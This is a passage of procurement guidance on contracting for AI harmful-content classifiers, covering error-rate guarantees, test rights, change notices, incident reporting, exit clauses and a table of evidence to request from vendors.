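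A guarantee about error rates needs a margin for chance. Suppose a vendor guarantees a miss rate of at most 10% on an agreed test of 1,000 harmful messages, and the deployer can cancel if it counts more than 100 misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would fail that test almost half the time. If the limit were 120 misses, the same classifier would fail about 2% of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 15% would fail more than 99% of the time. The contract also needs a limit on false alarms, and the vendor and deployer should agree in advance on whose policy defines harm and who settles disputed labels.

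Test rights should allow the deployer to send harmful messages, automate queries, compare the classifier with competing products and share the results with auditors. The vendor can reasonably ask for a chance to respond before publication and for a delay while it fixes a serious weakness.

Vendors should give notice of changes to thresholds, translation steps and default settings as well as to the model. Notice is most useful when the old and new versions are both available for a period, such as Google's 90 days. For urgent security updates, the vendor could give notice on the same day and keep the old version available for comparison only. RockCyber recommends requiring new evidence whenever the vendor retrains its model, which would keep customers from relying on results for a version that no longer exists.

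Schnurr proposes that suppliers warn customers about serious incidents, including those discovered in other companies' systems. For a classifier, a supplier could confidentially warn customers that a newly discovered way of disguising content gets past the filter, with enough detail for them to search their own logs. Notices that covered only outages would omit the failures that are hardest for deployers to detect.

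An exit clause should set a minimum notice period before the vendor shuts down the service and let the deployer keep its past scores. It should also permit the deployer to run a replacement alongside the old classifier and use the old scores to set the replacement's thresholds, because some contracts restrict using a vendor's outputs to develop a competing system.

If a vendor refuses all of this, RockCyber advises the buyer to interview the vendor's engineers and record what remains unknown as an accepted risk, naming who is responsible for it and what would trigger a new review.

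| Claim | Evidence to request | What it would show | Contract term that secures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Miss and false-alarm rates at the default threshold, the size and harmful share of the test set, and the labelling rules | How the classifier did on the vendor's test; the deployer still has to measure errors on its own traffic | Test rights, and limits on both error rates with a right to cancel |
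| Persistence | A version number in every response, a dated log of all changes, and results for old and new versions on the same test | Whether the classifier has changed since the deployer's test, and whether errors rose or fell on the vendor's test | Notice of change and a 90-day version overlap |
| Coverage | Results by language, kind of harm, input type and text length, and a list of known failures | Where the classifier is weak or untested, but not blind spots that nobody has found | Incident notice that includes misses discovered by other customers |
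| Independence | The base model, the main training datasets and the names of any underlying suppliers | Whether two products share a known component; only a test of both on the same messages measures their shared misses | The right to test competing products together, notice of a change of supplier, and an exit clause |
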